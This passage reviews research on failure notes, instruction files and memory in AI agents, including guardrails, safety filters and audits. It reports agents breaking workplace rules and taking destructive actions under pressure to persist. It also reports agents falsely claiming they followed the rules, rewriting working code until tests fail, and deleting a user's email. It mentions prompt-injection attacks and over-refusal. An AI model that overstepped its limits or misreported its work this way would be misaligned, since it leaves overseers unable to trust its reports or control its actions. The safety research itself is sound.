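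For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file conflicted with the code. The agent had to add a feature to each project, which required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. Each kind of conflict appeared in both directions, so a model's general preference for logging, for example, could not explain the results. Claude Code and Codex CLI followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the code in 4.2%.

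Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, yet in those runs it still followed the outdated file in 86% of its choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. It rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of the 80, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu trace this to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code inserts the instruction file into a message that includes the line "these instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior." The model sees the code only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hostile text in a web page or document can't take control of an agent. The same ranking places an outdated line in an instruction file above the code.

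If this explanation is right, another instruction should be able to reverse the outcome. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if the documentation and the code disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
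| Runs in which Codex rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

In all 160 runs with the sentence, both agents also reported the conflicts they found, so a team could use those reports to correct its file.

The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since an agent might follow any clear instruction about how to settle a conflict. A more direct test would be to deliver the outdated line as tool output and check whether the agent still follows it.

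### When the code should not win

Telling an agent to give the code priority over the file has a serious drawback for failure notes. In every project Xu and Wu built, the file was wrong and the code was right. But a team often writes a failure note because the existing code does something harmful. If the old code logs customers' personal data and a new note forbids this, an agent that gives the code priority may keep logging the data.

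*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested the opposite situation, in which the team wants new code to depart from the old. Agents produced working code in the new style in 59 of 60 trials when they had a written priority rule, 38 of 60 when they had only examples of the new style, and none of 60 without guidance. The tendency to follow written guidance over existing code, which made outdated files harmful, is useful in this situation.

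Neither source should therefore always take precedence. Xu and Wu suggest a better distinction, between descriptions of the code and rules for the agent. An agent can check a description such as "We use print for progress messages" against the code, but the state of the code can't make a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" false. Many failure notes are rules. A team using Xu and Wu's sentence could limit it to descriptions and list the safety rules it does not apply to, though nobody seems to have tested that version.

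Leaving an outdated rule in place can be worse than having no rule. In an experiment described in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), agents made choices such as whether to store money as whole cents or as decimal numbers that can pick up rounding errors. They chose the better option in all of more than 1,100 decisions when the written standard was correct, in 33% when there was no standard, and in none when the standard called for the worse option.

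### What outdated lines did in real projects

Outdated lines do not always make an agent fail. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on bug fixes with three outdated lines from active projects, each left unchanged, corrected or deleted. Across 732 runs, the agents fixed the bug almost every time under all three conditions.

How often they followed the outdated line depended on whether the task led them to it:

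- **A command for running tests** named a folder that had moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs, because every fix ended with running the tests.
- **A procedure for adding a component** also named an old folder. Agents used it in 55 of 80 runs, mostly when the bug report was vague and they needed somewhere to start looking.
- **The location of a piece of code** was wrong, but no task required that code. Agents never went there in 84 runs.

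The test command used the old folder, which no longer existed, so no tests ran. The computer still reported success because the agents had passed the output through a second command to shorten it, and that command had worked. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. The agents recovered, usually within a few steps, but an agent that trusted the reported success would have delivered an unchecked fix.

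No agent corrected the instruction file, and only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old location ended with a report that mentioned the problem. The agents hadn't been told to maintain the file, but because they left it unchanged, the next session will start with the same outdated line.

Correcting an outdated line worked better than deleting it. With the test command, Sonnet needed about 5.8 tool calls per task when the line was correct and 7.8 when it was outdated. It also needed about 7.8 when the line was missing, because it had to work out how to run the tests itself. The difference between the outdated and corrected versions was not statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. With the procedure, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs after the researchers deleted the line.

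It is unclear how many real files have this problem. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) found that the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects contained possible references to code that no longer exists. The true share is probably lower, because when one of them checked 50 of these references by hand, only 32 were clearly outdated.

A file's age is a poor guide to whether its contents are outdated. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) examined 367 files and found no more broken references in those that had stayed the same through many changes to the code than in the others. A program that checks whether each named file still exists is more useful, but it can't find every outdated failure note. For example, it would miss a note to avoid a software package because of a bug that the developers have since fixed, because the package still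 exists.

### How a deleted error can return

Deleting a bad note may not be enough if an agent writes its own lessons. Take the earlier example of an agent with two tools for exporting reports. The more reliable one, tool A, fails once by chance, and the agent stores a rule to use tool B. Then:

1. The agent follows the rule on later tasks, so it uses B every time.
2. The system saves those runs. The successful ones all show B, and none shows A.
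3. A model reads the saved runs and writes a new lesson that B is the right tool for exporting reports.
4. A developer deletes the original rule. The new lesson remains, and so do the records that could produce another one like it.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. For each new lesson, the risk depends on three things:

chance that an old error leads to a new stored error = chance that the source runs used a faulty rule × chance that the new lesson is then faulty × chance that the system stores it

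This suggests that a developer could break the cycle by stopping the system from learning from runs that used a faulty rule, improving how the model writes lessons, or checking lessons before storing them. The first option requires the system to record which rules were in the agent's context during each run, information that a simple list of lessons doesn't include.

The evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive but weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points. But a harmless rule about hard tasks would look harmful on this measure, and so would later rules about the same tasks. The paper also doesn't give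 the number of rules in each group.

### Stored lessons helped some models and hurt others

Wang and colleagues let agents learn over ten rounds of tasks, then tested them on held-out tasks. They used three open models and three benchmarks: ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), WebShop and ScienceWorld. The table shows the share of held-out tasks the agents completed.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | ExpeL | Stored lessons | Stored records | Anti-Persistence |
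|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 7.2% | 42.7% | 41.6% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 5.0% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 88.0% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 32.8% | 34.0% | 43.8% | 52.6% |
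| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.7% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 38.6% | 45.3% | 48.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 51.7% | 54.1% |

ExpeL, which keeps a shared list of lessons, cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2% but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%. A different system of stored lessons raised Llama's score to 42.7%, so storing lessons doesn't in itself explain the drop. The drop probably came from the lessons ExpeL produced with Llama or from how Llama used them, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

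The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates these results. The simple system of stored lessons beat having no memory in all nine settings. But in seven of them it did worse than a system that stored only records of past runs, so turning records into permanent lessons usually hurt performance.

A smaller experiment measured the immediate effect of incorrect lessons. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. It completed only about one fewer task with incorrect lessons than with none, so using a bad lesson once may do less harm than repeating it over many rounds.

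### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, which keeps the records of past runs but never stores the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the system chooses one of four ways to use the records. It can show the agent similar runs as they are, or have a model extract useful actions from successes, a broader plan from successes, or warnings from failures. The system discards this guidance after the task.

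To choose, the system looks at up to ten similar past tasks and scores each method:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

Here *N* is the number of past tasks considered and *n* is how many of them used that method. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the method needed an extra call to a model. The second term favours methods the system has rarely tried, so one early failure doesn't rule a method out for good.

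The clearest evidence for discarding lessons comes from a test in which the system generated the same kind of guidance but either stored it for later tasks or threw it away. Anti-Persistence, the version that threw it away, averaged 59.9% across nine settings, compared with 53.5% for stored records, 49.0% for stored lessons and 49.3% for both together.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
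|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding performed better in all four settings, and the gap was much larger on the weaker model. This doesn't show that error reproduction was the reason, since stored guidance could also hurt by not fitting later tasks or by taking up context space.

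With Gemma-4-31B, the method scored slightly lower than Reflexion on ALFWorld (97.3% against 98.0%) and lower than storing both records and lessons on ScienceWorld (54.1% against 56.3%). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that a stronger model has less to gain from discarding its lessons.

Another option is to check lessons before storing them, but the results are mixed. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, the stored-lesson system's score on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence cut its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. This was a single test with one model, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

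Errors can still carry over from one run to the next with Anti-Persistence, because temporary guidance shapes what the agent does, and the record of that run can mislead the model that writes the next guidance. In the example of the two export tools, the records would still show only tool B.

The approach also looks unsuitable for rare, severe failures. To protect a user from another deletion like the one in Summer Yue's inbox, the system would have to retrieve the record of that incident, choose to draw warnings from failures, and reach the right diagnosis before the agent touched the mailbox, and it would have to do this on every such task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding lessons also discards reliable ones, and suggest studying when outside verification would justify keeping a rule. A warning about mass deletion is a good candidate for keeping, because a person can check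 it once and failing to rediscover it could do so much harm.

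## Whether notes stop harmful actions

A note can raise an agent's success rate without preventing any harm, and a note that prevents harm can lower the success rate. An agent that refuses every request will never delete anything by mistake, but nobody would want to use it. Take a note that a team writes after an agent deletes its production database, the live one that customers depend on. Judging that note means answering three questions:

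1. **Does the same harm recur?** The agent should not delete that database again.
2. **Do related harms become rarer?** The agent might still wipe the only backup.
3. **Does the agent refuse legitimate work?** It might now refuse to clear a test database that a developer created an hour ago.

Over-refusal is refusing or abandoning work that the agent could have done safely. It needs its own measure because it can occur even when harmful actions fall. AgentGuard's rules, for example, made abnormal actions much rarer but also led to over-refusal. Dhuri's tests of forbidden actions were too small to settle any of the three questions.

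The next two systems were tested on different cases from the ones that produced their notes. The results are therefore evidence mainly about related harms and legitimate work, not about whether the original accident would happen again.

### A safety filter that learns from complaints

A guardrail is a filter, often a separate model, that reads a proposed action and either allows or refuses it. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) left a guardrail's weights unchanged and gave it notes based on mistakes that users reported, which could be harmful actions it had allowed or legitimate ones it had refused.

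At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the new reports into at most three general policies, and software merges policies that are nearly the same. The software also looks for groups of similar cases in which some actions should have been allowed and others refused, and writes local rules stating what made the difference. For example, coworkers may share information to coordinate routine work, but they may share a client's insurance details only if the recipient needs them.

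The guardrail sees a general policy only after enough evidence has built up. The system estimates how accurate the policy could be at worst, and the estimate has to reach 0.55. If *s* reports support a policy and none contradict it, then:

confidence = 0.05^(1 ÷ (*s* + 1))

A policy needs five reports to reach a confidence of 0.55. One report gives 0.22, four give just under 0.55 and five give 0.61. The policy needs about seven if one report contradicts it.

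The threshold is a sensible way to avoid basing a broad rule on one odd incident. But a general policy drawn from a single catastrophe could stay hidden until similar failures had happened several more times. A developer can set a lower threshold for policies that recommend refusal, though Kim and colleagues did not show how well that works. The count is also flawed because a new policy starts with credit for every report from that day with the same correct answer, even if the reports concern different hazards. Six unrelated complaints about needless refusals could therefore put a new permissive policy over the threshold immediately.

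The team simulated 5 to 10 days of use with two sets of privacy decisions and one set of harmful requests. The table shows the final scores on held-out cases, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail.

| Notes given to the guardrail | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| General policies only | 0.936 | 0.857 |
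| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Removing the local rules lowered LiSA's score the most when the reports were correct, to 0.931. When some reports were wrong, the largest drop came from removing the evidence threshold, which left LiSA at 0.854, about the same as general policies alone.

The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well the guardrail identifies actions to allow and actions to refuse. A guardrail that refused everything would score about 0.33 on an even mix of cases, so LiSA did not get its result just by refusing more. However, Kim and colleagues do not report harmful approvals and needless refusals separately, so we can't tell which kind of error remained. They also tested the guardrail on written scenarios rather than on an agent at work.

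Under both general policies the paper gives as examples, the guardrail should allow something, such as sharing public information. A note written after a mistaken refusal can therefore reduce over-refusal, though notes can also cause it.

### Updating the instructions and the filter together

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested notes on an agent that used tools. After each task, a model updated the agent's safety notes, which included general instructions, lessons from past tasks and advice on responding to a separate safety filter. After 512 tasks, the researchers also trained the filter on its own past decisions, penalizing it more for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm.

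One note came from a task about power outages in the north of a city. The agent acknowledged that it wasn't sure which part of the grid the user meant, but still sent a maintenance crew and tried to restore power. Under the resulting note, the agent should not change critical infrastructure while it is unsure what the user means. It should instead look for more information, ask the user or offer a plan.

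Over a series of 1,024 tasks, 28.4% ended in an unsafe outcome when the notes and filter stayed fixed, 18.0% when the notes were updated, and 14.0% when the researchers also trained the filter. Task completion rose across the same three setups, from 43.8% to 75.2% and then 76.1%.

These averages combine two quite different results. The table separates 100 held-out tasks involving ordinary safety from 200 in which an attacker tried to divert the agent.

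| | Ordinary tasks, unsafe | Ordinary tasks, completed | Attacks, unsafe | Attacks, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45% | 52% | 89.5% | 2% |
| Agent with filter | 29% | 69% | 22% | 0% |
| Initial notes and filter | 17% | 73% | 20% | 2% |
| Updated notes, same filter | 23% | 67% | 0% | 86.5% |
| Updated notes, trained filter | 23% | 68% | 0% | 88% |

The attack results are strong evidence that notes can prevent related harms, because the tasks came from four areas of work that the agent had not encountered while collecting its notes. They also show that the harm rate alone is not enough to judge the notes. With its initial notes, the agent avoided harm in 80% of the attack tasks but completed almost none of the work. With the updated notes, it avoided harm in all of them and completed most of the work.

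On ordinary tasks, the updated notes did slightly worse than the initial ones, with 23 unsafe outcomes instead of 17 and six fewer tasks completed. Differences this small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the updates helped. When Cheng and colleagues trained the filter on all 1,024 tasks instead of the first 512, the unsafe rate returned to 17%. Attacks may be easier to write notes about because many involve an instruction from someone with no authority to give it, while ordinary accidents probably have less in common.

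The study's task completion results measure over-refusal only indirectly, since an agent can fail for other reasons. On two other benchmarks, the filter's false alarm rate rose after training, from 13.6% to 14.0% on one and from 10.4% to 11.7% on the other. The filter also caught slightly more of the dangerous cases, so the increase in false alarms looks like a reasonable trade.

After each task, the note writer received the benchmark's verdict on whether the outcome was safe, sometimes with the evaluator's reasons. This is better information than it would usually have in deployment, where an agent may not find out that it has caused harm.

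### Safety advice that interrupts the work

Caution can make an agent less useful even when the agent doesn't refuse a task. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated household robots whose tasks were harmless but involved hazards, such as a flammable object near a stove. They compared general safety tips, which the model received at every step, with notes that appeared only when they matched a hazard.

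The system keeps a map of the objects in the room and asks the model to predict its next action. If that action would be dangerous in the current situation, or a hazard such as a running tap remains, the system shows the relevant note before the model acts, because a note shown only after a failure comes too late to serve as a warning.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B, completed | Qwen3-VL-8B, completed safely | GPT-4o, completed | GPT-4o, completed safely |
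|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety notes | 69.3% | 18.4% | 77.7% | 35.3% |
| Tips at every step | 57.6% | 30.2% | 71.7% | 31.2% |
| Notes when a hazard matches | 71.3% | 48.7% | 81.3% | 66.2% |

The tips made Qwen3-VL-8B safer but lowered its task completion rate by almost 12 points. They made GPT-4o less safe, and it completed fewer tasks. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B completed about as many tasks with the tips as without them, so the tips don't always reduce task completion.

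The comparison also changes the content of the notes, so timing may not explain the whole difference. In a closer test, the researchers selected the system's own rules by general similarity to the scene instead of by exact match with a hazard. Safe completion on Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 48.7% to 24.0%, and overall completion fell to 62.0%. Showing a safety note at the wrong moment can therefore undo much of its benefit.

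Some early notes also contained bad advice about timing. They led the model to turn off a tap before the cup was full, which removed the hazard but left the task unfinished. On 90 held-out tasks, these early notes cut completion from 63.3% to 60.0%. After the system revised the notes over 60 other tasks, completion rose to 64.4%, and safe completion reached 42.2%, compared with 17.8% without notes.

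### Violations that increase with memory

Memory can also cause harm when nothing in it looks dangerous. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that stored ordinary emails, forms and workflow notes. Almost none of these memories were failure notes, so the study does not test whether lessons from accidents make agents less safe.

Its method would suit such a test, though. A deployed agent may cause more violations over time simply because it receives more sensitive requests. To rule this out, the researchers saved copies of the agent's memory at different sizes and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store anything new. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if three things were true:

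- The agent's response was unsafe when it used the memory.
- Its response to the same request was safe without the memory.
- The unsafe content could have come from something the agent retrieved.

Researchers tested eight kinds of memory on simulated work for a medical practice and a university registrar, and on real emails from Enron. Violations generally increased as the memory grew. In the simulated offices, the violation rate reached about 30–50% for memories that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that kept only recent interactions.

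These rates overstate the risk in everyday use because the researchers chose requests that had already led to a violation in a pilot run. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose. The measure also counts harms that memory caused without subtracting those it prevented. That omission matters little for a store of old emails, but it would bias the measure against failure notes, whose purpose is to prevent harm.

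A second experiment, more relevant to notes, used OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, and a similar system called SecLaw. Each agent had its own earlier workflow note that could lead it to expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of routine conversations about software. Violations increased with the amount of surrounding text in all seven combinations of model and system. None of the agents pointed out the danger.

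The numbers don't carry over to failure notes, but three of the risks might:

- **Private details.** One kind of violation was to use one person's information when replying to somebody else. A failure note that names the customer involved in an incident creates the same opportunity.
- **Unsupported summaries.** In one example, a summary combined two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range. The agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000. Software that merges failure notes could also produce a claim that none of the incidents supports.
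- **Clutter.** Harmless text seemed to make agents less careful about an unsafe workflow. A long list of failure notes adds text too, but it consists of warnings, which may make an agent more careful. Repeating the experiment with failure notes as the surrounding text would show which effect is stronger.

### Rules that agents read and then broke

An agent can read a clear, relevant rule and still break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 simulated workplace scenarios in which the agent cannot finish its task without breaking a rule. A typical rule protects records that the organization has to keep. The person who assigned the task has no authority to waive the rule, and nobody is available to approve an exception. The right response is to do the part of the task that the rule allows, then stop and report back.

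In one version of each scenario, the rule appeared in an internal document that the agent was told to consult as part of the task. In another, the user stated the same rule in the request. The researchers ran each version with and without persistence, which meant instructing the agent to keep going until the work was finished and sending up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. The table gives average violation rates for 12 open models.

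| | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Rule stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Destructive actions only, rule in a document | 40.8% | 50.0% |
| Destructive actions only, rule stated by the user | 2.7% | 9.2% |

With persistence, 98.3% of violations of document rules happened after the rule had appeared in the agent's context. In a sample of these violations, the agent had usually written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. The gap between documents and user requests fits Xu and Wu's explanation that models give instructions priority over text they read through a tool.

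A failure note in a file that the agent opens during a task resembles the document rules. A note in an instruction file is more prominent to the model, so it may work better, but the study did not test that. The study also used ordinary workplace rules with no account of a past accident, and such an account might have made them more persuasive.

Individual models differed widely from the average. With persistence, violations of document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. In a third version of the scenarios, where no rule stood in the way, GLM 5.3 took the permitted action in 94.3% of runs, more often than any other model, so its low violation rate was not due to over-refusal. The study included no proprietary models, and every rule in it conflicted with the task, so its rates do not describe ordinary work.

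A team can't rely on the agent's own report to find violations either. In 60 of 178 sampled violations that occurred only with persistence, the agent falsely reported that it had followed the rule.

### A written rule and an enforced check

A team might give its AI agent the note "Never delete the production database." For the note to work, the software has to deliver it to the model. The model then has to identify that its next command would delete data, identify the database as the production one, and follow the note even if that means leaving the task unfinished. If any of these steps fails, the data could be deleted.

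The team could instead give the agent a database account without permission to delete production data. This is an enforced check, because the database rejects the deletion command whatever the model has read or decided, even if the agent has misunderstood the task or is trying very hard to finish it.

Even a very reliable agent can be dangerous if it has many chances to make the same mistake. If it follows a note against deleting a database 99% of the time and faces the choice 100 separate times, the chance that it never deletes the database is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

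Enforced checks have weaknesses too. This one works only if the agent can't use another account to delete the data. It also blocks legitimate deletions, so a person has to carry those out. That is a kind of over-refusal, but it is easier to manage because the database rejects the same actions every time and the team can see the error. The inconvenience seems well worth it when the loss is this severe and the action is this easy to define.

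### What hospitals do after an accident

Hospitals have faced the same choice between telling people to be careful and changing what they can do. After a serious accident, a hospital often carries out a root cause analysis to identify the causes and recommend changes. Researchers rate those recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable* (2018) describes the scale's strong actions as more likely than its weak ones to be effective and to last.

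Strong actions include physical changes that prevent an error, such as a connector that stops staff from attaching a hose to the wrong gas supply. Training, warnings and new policies count as weak because they depend on people remembering and following them. Most failure notes are weak by this standard.

Weak actions are very common. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, examined two years of investigations into serious incidents at 43 public hospitals and institutions in Hong Kong. They rated about 82% of the recommendations weak, 15% medium and 2% strong. The paper inconsistently reports 760 ratings for 658 recommendations, but weak ratings outnumber the others by too much for this to change the conclusion. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* also found that most proposals were weak, vague or lacked specific steps.

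*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 investigations that produced 731 proposed solutions. Training made up 20% of the solutions and reinforcing existing policy another 15.2%, so more than a third amounted to telling staff what to do. Process changes made up 19.6%. Several types of accident happened again despite repeated investigations.

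This recurrence is the best evidence here on whether the same harm comes back, but it doesn't prove that weak actions caused it. Some accidents will recur in any large hospital, and the review does not show how many more would have happened without the training. Investigators may also have misidentified the causes. Peerally and colleagues (2016), who describe a hospital that failed to learn from a cataract operation that used the wrong lens, argue that investigations often reduce several interacting causes to one simple story.

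The strength ratings are also judgements about which actions are likely to work, not measurements of accidents prevented. They may transfer imperfectly to agents, because software can show an agent the same note before every relevant action, whereas a nurse can forget last year's training. But the Unfinished-Bench results suggest that more reliable reminders alone do not make a written rule strong.

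### Hazards that software cannot define

An enforced check needs a precise description of what to block. An inappropriate disclosure is harder to describe than the deletion of a production database, because the same medical detail may be fine in a message to the patient's doctor and harmful in one to the patient's employer. A program that blocked every message containing medical information would prevent the harmful message but also make the agent useless to a clinic.

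Kim and colleagues argue that the hardest safety failures are those where what is acceptable depends on local privacy norms, company policies and users' expectations. Nobody can list all of these before deployment. Their results support using notes in such cases, because using reported mistakes substantially improved decisions about which information to share. The local rules helped because they recorded distinctions that a general policy had missed.

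Sometimes software can enforce part of a rule and leave the rest to the agent's judgement. In the power outage example, it could require a person to approve any change to the grid, which would protect the grid even if the agent ignored its notes. But it could not easily tell whether the agent had understood which area the user meant. A note about checking the area would still be useful, because it would make the agent less likely to ask a person to approve the wrong change.

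Notes can also give an agent instructions for continuing when a check stops it. In Cheng and colleagues' attack tasks, the agent completed none of its work with only a filter, but 86.5% with the same filter and updated notes. A team that has removed the agent's permission to delete production data could add a note with instructions to report the rejected command, leave the database alone and continue any work that doesn't depend on the deletion.

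## How to audit a set of failure notes

GAO urged NASA to measure whether its lessons worked, and ten years later NASA still had only usage data. A team with an AI agent can test whether a note works by running the same task with and without it and comparing the results. An audit combines these tests with quicker checks to decide what to do with each note.

Nobody seems to have tested a complete audit, but researchers have tested parts of one.

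| Step | What researchers have tested | What the team has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every note | Whether recorded reasons help a model prune a list | How much history is worth reconstructing |
| 2. Find duplicates, conflicts and outdated notes | How often some detectors are right | Which of two conflicting notes should win |
| 3. Test the notes that matter | An admission test for new notes, on benchmark tasks | Which notes matter and what could go wrong |
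| 4. Keep, narrow, merge, delete or replace each note | Narrowing and repairing notes, on benchmark tasks | Most of the decision |
| 5. Review the notes again later | Removing notes that keep failing | How often to review |

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles orders, refunds and customer email. Its instruction file contains six failure notes, all invented for this example.

### List every note

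The team starts by recording where each note came from, why it exists, when it applies and who is responsible for it.

| Note | Incident and date | Reason | Stated scope | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete customer records. | Agent deleted 40 accounts while removing duplicates, January | The shop could not restore them | All records | Data team |
| If the payment service times out, send the request again. | Agent told a customer that a payment did not exist, after one failed lookup, March | Timeouts are usually brief | All requests | Payments team |
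| Never send the same refund request twice. | Customer received an $80 refund twice, May | The shop lost money | All refunds | Payments team |
| Check the order number before writing to a customer. | Customer with two orders got the wrong delivery date, February | Customers may have several orders | All messages | Support team |
| Before emailing anyone, make sure the order is theirs. | Agent sent one customer's address to another, June | Privacy | All email | Support team |
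| Use the backup site for shipping labels because the main one fails. | Unknown, April | Unknown | All labels | None |

If nobody remembers an incident, "unknown" is better than a guess. In Chakrabarti's experiment, comments with irrelevant reasons seem to have led models to delete instructions that worked.

Software can lose this information without anyone noticing. IBM's system lost its counts of supporting lessons because it rebuilt each merged guideline's record from a fixed list of fields. Jayaram and colleagues found that this also dropped a label that another team relied on. A separate bug counted some lessons twice. The system now checks the counts and copies across unchanged any lesson that the model leaves out of a merge. A team that merges notes by hand could also check that no incident has gone missing.

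The team should also confirm that the notes reach the agent. An early IBM test on 50 tasks found no significant benefit from memory. IBM later discovered that part of the software had never saved any new lessons and had shown no error message, so the agent had been working with only the few lessons it started with. A simple check is to save the full text the model receives during a task and search it for the notes.

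### Find duplicates, conflicts and outdated notes

Comparing every note with every other one soon becomes impractical, but most pairs are unrelated and can be skipped. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, took this approach to search for problems in Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Code. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and by whether it required, forbade or advised something. Checking every pairing for five kinds of problem would have taken about 15,700 comparisons. Limiting the search to related blocks reduced this to between 100 and 200.

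Mason found 21 problems, including 13 overlaps and four direct contradictions. For example, one block required the agent to always use a to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code banned it. Mason estimates that a program could have found 20 of the problems from the labels without a language model. But Mason labelled the blocks and identified the problems by hand, so the study doesn't show how many problems an automatic version would miss.

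Mason also asked various models to read three companies' prompts and report anything interesting. The models produced 152 findings for about $0.27, but nobody recorded which findings were correct, so it is unclear how useful the method is.

A simpler approach is to have a model look for conflicts in whole files, but when dos Santos and colleagues tried this, the model was right about only 57% of the files it flagged. The same model was much better at finding rules that repeat what automatic formatting tools already enforce. A researcher confirmed 58 of the 62 files it flagged for this (93%). Such rules are usually safe to delete because the tools will still enforce them.

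The shop's six notes form 15 pairs, but only two pairs share a topic. The two notes about customer messages seem to mean the same thing. The two payment notes conflict if a refund request times out, because the agent must resend the request under one note and must not under the other. The agent can't tell from a timeout whether the refund went through, so resending the request could pay the customer twice.

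The method in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* finds outdated notes by extracting names from an instruction file and flagging those that were in the code when the file was created but are no longer there. It flagged 1.3% of about 18,000 references. The check can run automatically whenever the code changes, but it misses names added to the instruction file later. Claims about how the parts of a system fit together are harder to check, and *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) identifies them as a gap in this work.

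*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another way to notice changes. The author stores a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, alongside a document that describes the file. When the file's current hash no longer matches the stored one, someone knows to review the document. This catches changes that leave every name intact, but it can't show whether a change made the document wrong.

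None of these methods would flag the shop's note about shipping labels, because both sites still exist. The team has to look at evidence such as its logs instead. If the logs show that the main site handled 398 of the last 400 requests, the team can delete the note. It may describe a fault that somebody has since fixed, or it may have come from a single unlucky failure.

### An admission test for notes

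Tang and colleagues describe the most thorough test of individual notes. Their system tries each new note on three groups of tasks and keeps it only if it meets the limit set for each group.

**Gain** is the average change in score that the note produces on 8 target cases, which are new tasks where it should apply.

**Failure rate** covers 16 cases built to break the note. A case counts as a failure if the score falls or the note doesn't have its intended effect:

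failure rate = failed cases ÷ all cases built to break the note

**Damage** covers 16 tasks that the agent could already do:

damage = average fall in score, counting any improvement as zero

To pass by default, a note needs a gain of at least 3 percentage points, a failure rate of at most 5% and damage of at most 1 point. Because there are 16 cases built to break the note, failing even one gives a failure rate of 6.3% and rules it out. The damage measure is also strict, because improvements on some tasks can't cancel out losses on others.

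One note the system accepted was about booking round-trip flights. When the user has given both dates, the agent should select the round-trip option before searching, fill in both dates, and check that both flights are present before it books. The note passed all three limits: it exceeded the minimum gain, failed none of the 16 cases built to break it, and caused only 0.6 points of damage.

The rejected rule about following urgent instructions in a tool's output had the opposite result. It had 5 failures in 16 cases (31%), and damage was 4.9 points, almost five times the limit.

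An auditor can test a note on cases chosen to make it fail. These include cases that barely meet or narrowly miss the note's stated condition, tasks that look like the original but need a different action, and similar tasks that the agent has already solved. With about eight cases per note, Tang and colleagues found roughly twice as many harmful notes by choosing cases this way as by choosing them at random.

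Measuring gain alone would be a mistake. In one run, the system examined 380 candidate notes and admitted 104. It rejected another 101 that had enough gain but an average failure rate of 22.8%.

### How well the admission test works

Tang and colleagues compared their method with the playbook system ACE and with A-Mem, which links related memories. The table pairs each system with the version of Tang's method that used the same model.

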